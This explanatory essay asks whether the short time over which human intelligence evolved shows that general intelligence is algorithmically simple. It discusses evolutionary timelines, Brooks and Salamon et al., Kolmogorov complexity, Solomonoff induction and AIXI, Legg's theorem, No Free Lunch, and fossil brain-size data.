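# Does the fast evolution of human intelligence show that intelligence is algorithmically simple?

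## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Humans can learn and reason about nearly any subject, including ones their distant ancestors never encountered, such as algebra and chemistry. This ability, called general intelligence, is recent. Life on Earth is at least 3.5 billion years old and animals have had brains of some kind for more than half a billion years, but the human line split from the chimpanzee line only six or seven million years ago. Some AI researchers and forecasters conclude from these dates that general intelligence must be algorithmically simple, meaning that a fairly short computer program could produce it. They argue that evolution had no time to add much new machinery to the brain. If they are right, a small group of programmers with one good idea might build a machine that thinks as well as a person does. Critics can accept the dates and still deny that they support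 such a strong conclusion.

### The dates, and how natural selection works

The percentages in this table take 3.5 billion years as the whole history of life.

| Event | Roughly how long ago | Share of life's history since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oldest widely accepted traces of life | 3.5 billion years | 100% |
| First nervous systems | 600 million years | 17% |
| First mammals | 225 million years | 6% |
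| First primates | more than 60 million years | 2% |
| Split between the human and chimpanzee lines | 6 to 7 million years | 0.2% |
| Earliest known member of the genus *Homo* | 2.8 million years | 0.08% |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 0.01% |

Several of these dates could change. The first nervous systems left almost no fossils, so researchers infer their age from the DNA of living animals and from fossil tracks. Genetic estimates of the chimpanzee split depend on the assumed mutation rate and range over several million years. No likely correction would change the general picture. The choice of comparison period matters more. The human line has existed for about 0.2% of the history of life, but about 1% of the time in which animals have had nervous systems. The second figure is fairer for a question about brains, because for the first few billion years of life there were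 no neurons for natural selection to improve.

Biologists hold natural selection mainly responsible for complex organs such as eyes and brains. We can think of it as an undirected search through possible designs. Copying errors in DNA make offspring differ slightly from their parents. Some of these differences help their carriers leave more offspring, who inherit them. Over many generations, such a difference can spread through the whole population, and later useful errors then build on it.

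Natural selection has no foresight. A variant spreads by selection only if it helps its carriers in the conditions they live in, so selection cannot favor a mutation for the value it would have in combination with three others that do not yet exist. Selection can only modify animals that are already alive and breeding, whereas an engineer can scrap a bad design and start again. Each modification takes time to arise and then to spread. If a generation lasts 25 years, 6.5 million years contain about 260,000 generations. That is far fewer than came before, since earlier animals had hundreds of millions of years and many of them bred every year.

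### The argument in five steps

Written out as premises and conclusions, the argument runs as follows.

1. The change from ape to human was fast.
2. Natural selection can add only a little new design in so short a time.
3. So the difference in design between an ape's mind and a human mind is small.
4. So general intelligence is algorithmically simple.
5. So engineers may find it soon, or suddenly.

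The plainest version of the first four steps appears in the comments on *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, ChrisHallquist (2012) argued that the brain consists of specialised regions, some of them probably with intricate wiring of their own. One reader summarised the opposite view, which holds that there has been time for only a few complex adaptations since our ancestors split from the other primates. Since chimpanzees show no sign of being adapted for mathematics, the argument goes, human mathematical ability must come from some general intelligence that works on all kinds of tasks, plus perhaps a few specific adaptations. The reply was that humans may owe most of their advantage to learning from one another.

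Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned brain theorist, proposed what the small change might have been. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that a few million years were probably too short for selection to discover several complex new capabilities, but long enough to make more copies of existing circuits. The circuits he means are those of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which he thinks runs a single learning algorithm (a procedure for acquiring knowledge and skills) throughout. Others have drawn different conclusions from the same shortage of time. The psychologist Michael Tomasello used it to argue for one social adaptation that made culture possible, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky appealed to human evolution in arguing that AI might advance abruptly.

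Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims to be settled by fossils and genetics. Step 3 follows from them reasonably well. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, even if step 3 is true, because a small difference between two things puts no limit on the size of what they share. Suppose a programmer adds two hundred lines to a word processor with ten million lines of code, and it can now check grammar. We can infer something about the length of the update from the time it took to write, but nothing about the length of the word processor. Anyone who wanted this kind of grammar checker without already having the word processor would need all ten million lines. Similarly, a full description of a human mind need be no longer than a description of an ape's mind plus a list of the changes. If the description of the ape's mind is enormous, the total may be enormous too, however short the list.

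Step 4 requires an extra premise about the design that apes already had. One option is to claim that this design was itself simple, so a small addition would leave it simple. The other is to claim that the inherited machinery is irrelevant to general intelligence, because it serves functions such as breathing, balance and mating, and a thinking machine could do without it. Supporting the first claim requires looking at how brains evolved long before there were humans. The second is harder to test by looking at animals, since every generally intelligent creature studied so far also has this other machinery.

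There are reasons to think that the inherited part was substantial. Bennett (2023), in *A brief history of intelligence*, divides the evolution of the human mind into five breakthroughs: steering in the earliest animals with a left and a right side, learning by trial and error in early vertebrates, the mental simulation of possible actions in early mammals, the modelling of other minds in early primates, and language in early humans. Four of these five were in place before the human line began. Other authors would divide this history differently, and the number of breakthroughs doesn't measure how much design each one took. A more specific example comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. According to the magazine Sapiens, her team's work revealed a subtle change in the organisation of the brain without which humans could not have evolved. It happened more than 60 million years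 ago, soon after primates separated from their rodent-like relatives, and so long before the few million years that the argument is about. This change may also have been small, in which case the whole design could still be simple, but the speed of *human* evolution would no longer be the evidence for that.

Step 5 also needs more support. A short program for intelligence could remain undiscovered for a long time, just as a twelve-character password is very short but still very hard to guess. It could also need more computing power than anyone has. Step 4 would support only the narrower claim that if someone finds the right program, writing it down will not take a huge number of programmers.

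### Brooks and the order of difficulty

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made one of the earliest and best-known statements of the argument in *Intelligence without Representation*, written in 1987 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991. Most AI research at the time dealt with reasoning over symbols, such as proving theorems or diagnosing diseases from rules that experts had supplied. Brooks thought researchers should start instead with simple robots that could get around in real rooms full of people and furniture, and then add abilities in layers.

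Brooks based part of his argument on the evolutionary record. In his chronology, single-celled life arose about 3.5 billion years ago, and the first fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Mammals appeared 250 million years ago, the immediate predecessors of the great apes 18 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Agriculture is 10,000 years old, writing less than 5,000, and expert knowledge a few hundred. Brooks concluded that problem solving, language, expertise and reason "are all pretty simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By "essence" he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He thought this was the hard part because it took nearly all of that time to evolve.

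Some of his dates are outdated. He put the first primates at 120 million years ago, about twice the age of the oldest fossils that palaeontologists classify as primates, and he dated humans to 2.5 million years ago, when they were not much like us. Neither correction weakens his argument, because on his own figures everything after the predecessors of the great apes fits into the last half of one per cent of the history of life.

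The bigger problem is that he treats elapsed time as a measure of how hard something was to evolve. For most of the three billion years before the first vertebrates, there were no animals. That delay may have had to do with the supply of oxygen, or with how hard it is for complex cells to evolve from bacteria, so it is poor evidence that seeing and walking are difficult. Farming and writing, which appeared in the last 10,000 years, are learned. People who lived before writing had the same kind of brain as people today, so this period shows how much a human brain can learn once other people have something to teach it. Literacy did not require a new organ to evolve, so the speed at which it spread is no guide to how fast natural selection works.

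Brooks accepted something like steps 1 to 3 but was careful about step 4, where the argument is weakest. The word "once" in his conclusion limits it to the claim that reason is simple for a creature that can already perceive and act. He did not infer that intelligence as a whole is simple, because he took the timeline to show that nearly all of the difficulty lay in machinery that apes, and even lizards, already had. He drew a lesson about where engineers should start, but AI research since then has not followed the order he expected.

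The conclusion depends heavily on the starting point, as a more recent exchange shows. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, brought up a view of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), that a machine with the mind of a squirrel would be most of the way to general intelligence. Patel suggested that squirrel-level intelligence had appeared almost as soon as there was enough oxygen for active animals, around 600 million years ago, and wondered whether this meant the algorithm would be quite simple. Brooks used the same style of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion about animal minds, that perception and movement are hard, because he measured from the origin of life rather than from when there was enough oxygen.

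Patel's date is also much too early. Squirrels are mammals, and the first mammals appeared more than 300 million years after the start of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that began about 540 million years ago. "Almost as soon as" is therefore wrong if the claim is about a squirrel's mind rather than the first animal with a brain. Patel's guest, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, said it was hard to tell, but his intuition was that intelligence is a fairly rare event. He allowed that a few hundred million years of animals is not very long on the scale of the planet. He thought it would be useful to ask how often intelligence had arisen separately, and mentioned ravens, which are clever and have brains quite unlike ours.

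### Intelligibility as a question for forecasters

Before Karpathy made his suggestion, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) had used separate origins of intelligence as evidence in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, a short conference paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They define the intelligibility of intelligence as how far one could derive efficient algorithms for general intelligence from a few simple principles, as a physicist derives results from a theory, without piling up solutions to special cases. They place John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, at the most intelligible extreme, since he joked that human-level AI might take 1.7 Einsteins and a few other great physicists, followed by a fraction of a Manhattan Project. They place the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby at the other extreme, since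 they compare the mind to a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each problem that our ancestors faced.

This is close to the question of algorithmic simplicity, but the word "efficient" makes it more demanding. Salamon and colleagues point out that some learning algorithms fit in 100 lines of Python and would eventually predict any data source at least as well as any other computable predictor, but only with unlimited computing power. These programs are very simple, but their existence doesn't settle whether any simple program could do this on a real computer.

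They argue that the answer matters for how AI will arrive. The more intelligible intelligence is, the more one should expect human-level AI to come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and then to improve quickly past the human level. People would also be more likely to understand such systems well enough to show that they are safe. If intelligence instead consists of many special cases, progress should be gradual, and the resulting machines should be too complicated for anyone to prove much about them.

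They look first at evidence from animals, asking how much engineering effort evolution needed and whether its methods were general. They argue that if intelligence is intelligible, adding more copies of existing brain structures should make an animal smarter, just as adding circuits of a fixed design makes a parallel computer faster. If it is not, no simple mutation should help much, just as no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book yields the numbers in the second half. They cite studies in which brain size correlates with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species, and count this as evidence for intelligibility.

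A correlation between brain size and ability seems better evidence for step 3 than for step 4. It suggests that selection had an easy way to improve a brain that already worked, but it leaves largely open how intricate that brain was. Similarly, a factory can double its output of watches by adding a second, identical production line, which is a simple change even though the watches are as intricate as before.

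Their second piece of evidence supports the missing premise more directly. Complex learning evolved separately in cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), crows and their relatives, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses resembled a flatworm. If several lineages evolved complex learning independently from such a modest beginning, then it is relatively easy to evolve, and the design that apes inherited may not have been so formidable. But Salamon and colleagues caution that this evidence could mislead, because the economist Robin Hanson had argued that the first nervous systems might have needed a coincidence so unlikely that it never happens on most planets with life, and we would find ourselves on a planet where it had happened no matter how rare it was.

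Other observations in the paper support both sides. People are good at ancient tasks such as seeing and finding their way, and bad at long mental arithmetic, and they often handle new problems by using old abilities, as when they picture an abstract idea. The three take this as a sign that specific abilities evolve more easily than general-purpose thinking, and also that enough specific abilities together can approximate general-purpose thinking. They see a similar mixture in culture, where the scientific method has made communities more capable, but so have potato farming and Arabic numerals. The history of AI up to 2010 also looked mixed to them, with some progress from general ideas and some from special tricks.

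They argue from brain size, repeated evolution and the theory of computation, and never from the few million years between apes and humans. They say their results "weakly suggest" that methods for designing intelligent systems may be relatively intelligible, and they call the evidence extremely preliminary. To improve on it, they suggest, among other things, more research on animal intelligence, measurements of how much particular cultural inventions help people to think, and work on practical approximations to the universal learning algorithms.

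## What would it mean for intelligence to be algorithmically simple?

Step 4 of the argument is that general intelligence is algorithmically simple. Computer scientists have a precise measure of this kind of simplicity, which gives the claim a much more definite meaning than the everyday word "simple" does. With this measure, we can also see some ways the claim could be true but of no use to anyone who wants to build a mind.

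### Measuring complexity by program length

The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gives the formula in a short guide to the field, *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007):

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the object, written as a string of ones and zeros, U is some fixed general-purpose computer, and l(p) is the length in bits of a program p. K(x) is the smallest length among all the programs that make U print x. In an encyclopedia article, *Algorithmic complexity*, Hutter compares two strings of 32 digits:

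- 01010101010101010101010101010101
- 11001000011000011101111011101100

The first string is just "01" sixteen times. The second has no obvious pattern, and presumably the shortest way to describe it is to write it out. A Python program that prints the first string needs 14 characters, and one that prints the second by quoting it needs 41. The gap widens as the strings get longer. A program that prints a million digits of the first pattern needs only 18 characters, while one that prints the results of a million coin flips must almost always be about as long as the list of results.

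Most strings, like the coin flips, have no program much shorter than themselves. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites a bound showing that at most one string in 500,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter than itself. But an object can look complicated and still have a short program. The digits of pi look random, yet a few lines of code can generate any number of them. So the complicated arrangement of cells in a brain does not by itself show that the brain's design takes a long program to specify.

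The measure depends on the choice of computer, but only up to a constant, because a program for one computer will run on another once we add an interpreter of fixed length. This constant would be much larger than the difference in complexity between two strings of 32 digits, but it matters much less when asking whether a mind takes a thousand lines of code or a billion.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string. Finding a short program for an object proves that its complexity is low, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter program does not exist. Believers in a simple algorithm for intelligence could therefore prove their case by writing the algorithm down, whereas sceptics can only point out that nobody has done so yet.

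Algorithmic complexity is defined for strings, so to apply it to intelligence we also have to decide which programs count as intelligent. Once we have a standard, such as being able to learn any job that people can learn, the complexity of intelligence is the length of the shortest program that meets it. The design of the human brain gives at most an upper limit on that length, because evolution may have produced something far longer than necessary.

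The gap between steps 3 and 4 can be written in the same notation, with K(human | ape) for the length of the shortest program that turns the ape design into the human one. Up to a constant:

K(human) ≤ K(ape) + K(human | ape)

A short period of evolution can at best show that the last term is small.

### Four meanings of "simple"

Someone who calls intelligence simple might mean any of these:

- **Short:** a short program would produce it.
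- **Easy to find:** evolution or a team of engineers would come across it fairly soon.
- **Understandable:** a person could follow how it works and why.
- **Cheap to run:** it needs no more time and hardware than a brain or an affordable computer can supply.

Algorithmic simplicity is only the first of these. Universal search, a method devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, shows how much they can differ. Suppose you have two algorithms for a problem and don't know which is faster. You can run both at half speed and stop when either finds the answer, which takes at most twice as long as the faster one would take alone. Levin's method does this with every possible program at once. A program of length l gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, and the method checks each output until one solves the problem.

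Universal search is simple enough that the last paragraph covers most of it, but it is far too slow to be practical. If the only program that solves a problem is 100 bits long, it gets about one part in 10³⁰ of the computing time. A program that would finish in a microsecond on its own would then take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, or roughly three million times the age of the universe. The program is only about as long as a dozen characters of text and runs quickly, but it is very hard to find. Hutter found a more general method that avoids the huge multiplying factor but adds an even larger fixed amount of computing time.

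A dictionary has the opposite properties. No short program can reproduce its contents, but it is easy to understand, and looking up a word takes almost no computation.

Levin's version of complexity combines a program's length with its running time. It adds the logarithm of the time to the length, so each doubling of the time counts as one more bit. This is too lenient for our purpose, since running for 2¹⁰⁰ steps adds only 100 bits. It seems better to set limits on time and memory and look for the shortest program that stays within them. For an argument from evolution, the obvious limits are those of a brain, because every mind that evolution produced had to run on one.

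### The learning algorithm and what it learns

A full description of an adult's mind would have to include a language, a few trades or hobbies, and the faces of hundreds of acquaintances. But the mind is the result of running a learning algorithm on the person's experience, so its complexity is at most that of the algorithm plus that of the experience. A very short algorithm could therefore produce a mind with a very long description.

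People can lose learned content while the learning algorithm stays the same. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland lost kayaks, bows and arrows, and the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing, apparently after an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the group. The survivors remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them. When a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island in about 1862, the Polar Inuit immediately took up the lost tools again. Forty years is far too short for brain evolution to explain either the loss or the recovery.

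Natural selection acts on what genes pass on, so the speed of human evolution can be evidence only about the learning algorithm and any inborn knowledge. Step 4 should then be that a short program, given experience like a person's, could learn to be intelligent. This claim is weaker than it first appears, because whoever found such a program would still have to supply the experience, which for humans means years of childhood among people who already know a great deal. AI models can also be divided into a learning algorithm and what it learns, and the code that trains a model is tiny compared with the list of numbers the model learns.

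### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

If computing power were unlimited, we would already have a short program of this kind, at least on paper. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a general method for predicting how a sequence will continue. It considers every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, and gives a program of length l the weight 2⁻ˡ. It then predicts what comes next by adding up the weights of the programs that produce each possible continuation.

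Suppose the data are the 32 alternating digits above. One program prints "01" forever. Another prints "01" sixteen times and then switches to zeros, which takes extra instructions. If these add 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth of the first's weight, so the method confidently predicts that the alternation will continue. It would quickly revise this prediction if a run of zeros appeared. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a proof that this method, now known as Solomonoff induction, makes hardly more errors than a predictor that knew the true source of the data from the start. If that predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term that grows like the square root of E.

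Hutter extended this from prediction to action in 2000. His theoretical agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, allowing for everything it might learn and do later. Its definition fits on a few lines. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence".

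As *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI. Some programs run forever without printing the next digit, and no general method can identify them all, so a computer can never finish adding up the programs' predictions. It can compute better and better approximations of Solomonoff induction, though without any way to tell how close they are. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can't be approximated even in this way. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and no amount of computing is sure to reveal the tie. They also show that this kind of approximation is possible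 for an agent that accepts actions slightly worse than the best one.

Existing approximations of AIXI are of little practical use so far. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, compare AIXI to thermodynamics, because engineers can't design a modern engine from thermodynamics alone.

Even a "nearly parameter-free" agent depends on the computer used to measure program length, because that choice affects the weight of each hypothesis. A bad choice can ruin the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an example from Leike and Hutter in which the weights make AIXI nearly certain at the start that any departure from a fixed routine will bring it zero reward forever. If the routine brings a tolerable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers its mistake. An agent with unlimited time and a sensible starting point might not need much help from its designer,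 but a real animal has to learn quickly enough to survive, so good starting assumptions could be a large part of its design.

Step 4 is therefore worth arguing about only as a claim about programs that are both short and affordable.

### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, examined whether a predictor could be short and nearly universal and still run on a computer. His answer is largely negative, though it depends on a condition that matters a great deal here.

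Legg considers endless sequences of ones and zeros that some program generates. A predictor is a program that reads the first part of a sequence and always outputs a guess at the next digit. It *learns to predict* a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. It can use any amount of time, memory and data. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

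The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence that it always gets wrong. The predictor guesses each digit after seeing the previous ones, and the actual digit is always the opposite of its guess. For example, if a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, the sequence that defeats it is 101010…, which is simple. In general, a program for the defeating sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. A simple predictor therefore always fails on some simple sequence. If a predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity above n, so the predictor's own complexity can't be much less than n.

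The word "every" is essential, because Legg also shows that simple predictors can learn some sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a program that looks for repetition will eventually learn to predict any repeating block of digits, even if a billion coin flips generated the block.

Another result in the paper is more favorable to the idea of a simple algorithm. Legg proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n digits can be generated by a program in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once n is large enough. Any process that we could feasibly simulate on a computer falls well within this limit. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, keeps those that match the data, and copies the prediction of the first one on an ordered list. The sequences that require complex predictors take so much computation to generate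 that we would probably never meet one.

But this predictor is also impractically slow. After 100 digits, it would need around 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps to guess the next one. If we require a predictor to be fast as well as short, the difficulty returns, because Legg's proof still works when the measure of complexity includes computing time. For any fast predictor, we can generate a sequence by running the predictor and flipping each guess. This is about as fast as the predictor itself, and the predictor gets every digit wrong.

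How much this matters for animals depends on whether their surroundings behave like the defeating sequence. Rivers and fruit trees don't change to contradict an animal's predictions. Rivals and predators sometimes act against those predictions, but they can't simulate another animal's brain perfectly. The theorem rules out a practical predictor that never fails, but no animal has ever predicted that well. It leaves open whether a short, practical program could learn the things that people actually learn. It also sets no standard for speed, since a predictor that makes a trillion mistakes before getting everything right still counts as having learned.

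Very general predictors exist, but Legg's last theorem shows that beyond a certain level of complexity, no mathematical proof can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level. Legg puts the level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and computer. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, and then print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which is impossible by the first theorem. Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

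### No Free Lunch

The No Free Lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, are another common reason for doubting that a simple general learner could exist. In one version, every learning algorithm has the same average accuracy on unseen cases across all possible problems. For yes-or-no questions, that average is 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

Suppose you know which of ten mushrooms are poisonous and have to judge an eleventh. If every possible assignment of "poisonous" and "edible" to the eleven is equally likely, knowing about the first ten doesn't help you judge the eleventh. For each assignment in which the eleventh is edible, there is another that is the same for the first ten but has the eleventh as poisonous. You can learn about mushrooms only if poisonous ones tend to resemble each other, and your method of learning has to assume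 some such resemblance.

The theorems imply that no algorithm can learn without assumptions. This doesn't mean that each kind of problem needs its own algorithm, because the theorems average over all possible worlds, nearly all of which have no patterns. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this premise absurd for real situations. They argue that if the world has some structure, a general preference for simple explanations is enough, without specifying that structure in advance. This preference takes very few bits to state.

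Goldblum and colleagues support this with experiments. They took tables of data, such as records of flight delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them as if they were images, and gave them to neural networks designed for recognising pictures. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases, even though nothing in the tables corresponds to shapes or edges. They also found that language models give more probability to number sequences with short descriptions, even before training. Evidently, at least some of what makes a learner good at one subject also helps with others that seem unrelated.

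Salamon and colleagues infer from the same theorems that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share regularities that it exploits. But the theorems don't determine how much a learner must know about these regularities in advance to learn as quickly as a child does, so the assumptions it needs could be very short or very long.

### A mind made of special-purpose tools

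The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, expect it to be more like the library. In Boyd and colleagues' summary of their reasoning, broad problems are much harder to solve than narrow ones, so selection should produce many mechanisms that each handle one recurring problem, such as finding food, choosing a mate or managing alliances. Each mechanism has built-in knowledge of its subject. On this account, men tend to be attracted to young women because our ancestors formed long partnerships, whereas male chimpanzees do not form such partnerships and prefer older females, who may make better mothers. An all-purpose learner would have to discover everything from scratch and might not live long enough to reproduce. Cosmides and Tooby write that evolved minds at first seem to face a choice between "general ineptitude or narrow competences".

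If they are right about the mind as a whole, a full description of it has to list many tools, and step 4 looks doubtful. But if the tools are variations on a common plan, a short program could generate most of them, much as one recipe with a few changes makes twenty kinds of biscuit. And a single general-purpose mechanism could be so intricate that it needs a long program. So evidence about how many tools the mind has bears on how long its description is, but doesn't settle it.

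The main objection to a purely special-purpose mind is that people can learn things for which evolution did not prepare them. Our ancestors left Africa as tropical foragers, and some of their descendants have lived by hunting seals through sea ice. Boyd and colleagues point out that such ways of life depend mainly on knowledge and tools, and relatively little on genetic changes. Cosmides and Tooby accept that humans are flexible, and propose that we alone evolved an "improvisational intelligence", which uses reasoning about cause and effect to solve new problems as they arise.

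Boyd and colleagues doubt that people can improvise very far without help from others. Their example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which became trapped in the ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic in 1846. All its members eventually died, although the local Netsilik people had lived there for almost a thousand years. The sailors were presumably as clever as the Netsilik and had about two years to work out how to survive. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him, and his crew survived. This suggests that individual ingenuity alone does not explain human success. It is not evidence against general learning, because neither Amundsen nor the Netsilik had an inborn mechanism for hunting seals or building snow houses.

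Specialised regions in the adult brain don't settle the matter either. People who can read have a small area on the left side of the brain that responds strongly to written words. This area can hardly have evolved for reading, because writing is so recent. It becomes specialised as a person learns to read, and a scan of an adult brain doesn't show which other specialised areas also developed through learning.

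## How fast did the human brain grow, and did more than its size change?

Step 1 of the argument is that the change from ape to human was fast. Fossils let us test this best for brain size, because a skull preserves the space that the brain filled. This space, the endocranial volume, is slightly larger than the brain, and it roughly tripled in the human line in three million years. That was fast compared with most other mammals but extremely slow compared with what animal breeders can achieve. We also can't infer much about the brain's design from growth alone, because a bigger brain might contain only more of the same circuits.

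### Brain volumes in the human line

The averages for the first eight species in this table come from Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*. All the dates are approximate.

| Species | Lived (years ago) | Average volume (cm³) | Skulls measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million | 458 | 6 |
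| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3.3 to 2.1 million | 464 | 8 |
| *Paranthropus boisei* | 2.3 to 1.2 million | 481 | 10 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4 to 1.4 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo rudolfensis* | about 2 million | 726 | 3 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to 110,000 | 969 | 40 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 | 1,426 | 23 |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossils) | from 300,000 | 1,478 | 66 |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000 to 236,000 | 465 to 610 | a few |
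| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 to 60,000 | about 420 | 1 |

The australopiths at the top of the table had brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, which takes up a little under 400 cubic centimetres. Brain size varied widely around the averages in the table. *Homo erectus* lived for well over a million years, and its brain size ranged from about 550 cubic centimetres in early skulls from Georgia to about 1,200 in late ones from Java. Not every branch followed the trend. *Paranthropus boisei*, a relative with huge jaws and teeth, lived at the same time as early *Homo*, but its brain stayed close to australopith size.

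### Steady growth or bursts?

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier datasets into one series of 233 skulls from the last 3.2 million years. He averaged the brain volumes over 100,000-year intervals, about as finely as geologists can date the fossils, and found two periods of growth. Brain size changed little until about 2 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed nearly level until 700,000 years ago, and then grew again until the end of the last ice age. It has fallen slightly since. The fossil members of our species average 1,478 cubic centimetres, compared with 1,244 for a nineteenth-century sample of 906 people that Gingerich uses, although differences in method may explain part of the gap.

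Whether the bursts show up depends partly on the length of the time steps. With steps of 50,000 years, Gingerich could no longer distinguish the two periods of growth from random wandering. With steps of 200,000 years he could, but then the periods when brain size stayed level looked random.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found, in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, that brains grew within species, rather than each new species starting out with a larger brain. Differences in brain size between species followed body mass, with no further trend through time. Brain size increased faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. The team used 285 skull volumes and 431 estimates of body mass from 21 species or populations, going back about seven million years. Experts disagree about the age of many fossils, the species they belong to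 and how those species are related, so the team ran each analysis 1,000 times with different plausible answers.

Püschel and colleagues could adjust only roughly for body mass, because 184 of the 285 skulls had no body mass estimate of their own. They gave each of these a random value from the range for its species, sometimes narrowed by period and region. Random values would tend to hide any link between body mass and brain size within a species, so it isn't surprising that they found none. But living primates also show only a weak link, and filling the gaps another way led to the same results.

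Some palaeontologists distrust the idea of a single upward trend in brain size. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* traces this idea to a time when few fossils were known, and to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who claimed in 1950 that only one human species could live at a time. It describes the field as still "mesmerized" by the idea. If there were many species, average brain size could rise simply because small-brained species died out more often. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite an estimate that this process accounts for 12 to 36 per cent of the increase, depending on how many species one recognises, and that the rest took place within lineages.

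Growth within lineages is what we would expect if many gene variants each added a little tissue. It fits less well with the idea that one mutation suddenly produced the human brain, or at least its size.

### The rate per generation

Suppose that average brain volume rose from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in 3 million years. At 25 years a generation, that is 120,000 generations. If the volume grew by the same proportion in each one, the rate was:

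ln(1,350 / 450) / 120,000 = 1.0986 / 120,000 ≈ 0.0000092

The brain grew by about 0.0009 per cent per generation. That is an average of 7.5 cubic millimetres, roughly the volume of a cube 2 millimetres wide.

Biologists often measure evolution in standard deviations, because a change of 1 per cent means more in a trait that hardly varies than in one that varies a lot. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 per cent of the mean, so the rate comes to roughly 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. Gingerich gets almost the same figure by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of his 233 volumes. At that rate, human height would increase by less than a hundredth of a millimetre per generation.

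Very weak selection could produce this growth. If genes account for half of the variation in brain size, it would be enough, on average, for the one person in every 20,000 with the smallest brain to have no children.

### Fast compared with what?

Breeders can change brain size far more quickly. In an experiment reported in 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred some guppies for large brains relative to their bodies and others for small ones. After two generations, the groups' relative brain sizes differed by about 9 per cent. Even if only half of this difference came from growth in the large-brained group, its brains grew by more than 2 per cent per generation, over two thousand times the human rate.

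Wild animals can also change quickly for short periods. Gingerich compares the human series with 814 rates from field studies of living populations, whose median is 0.15 standard deviations per generation. At that speed, a brain could triple in size in about 73 generations, or less than 2,000 years. He extrapolates from differences between fossils of various ages to estimate that human brain size also changed by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next.

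This last estimate is probably too high, because most of Gingerich's fossil samples contain only a few skulls. Two skulls from the same century would differ because people differ, and the extrapolation counts that difference as evolution. When he averages the fossils in steps of 100,000 years and smooths the result, the rate falls to 0.003. Even at that rate, the brain would triple in size in only about 90,000 years.

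Populations rarely sustain such speeds, because selection keeps changing direction. Some Galápagos finches, for instance, evolve larger beaks after a drought and smaller ones again after wet years. Over a million years these changes mostly cancel out, so long-term rates are nearly always much lower than short-term ones. The human trend was slow partly because it is an average over such a long time.

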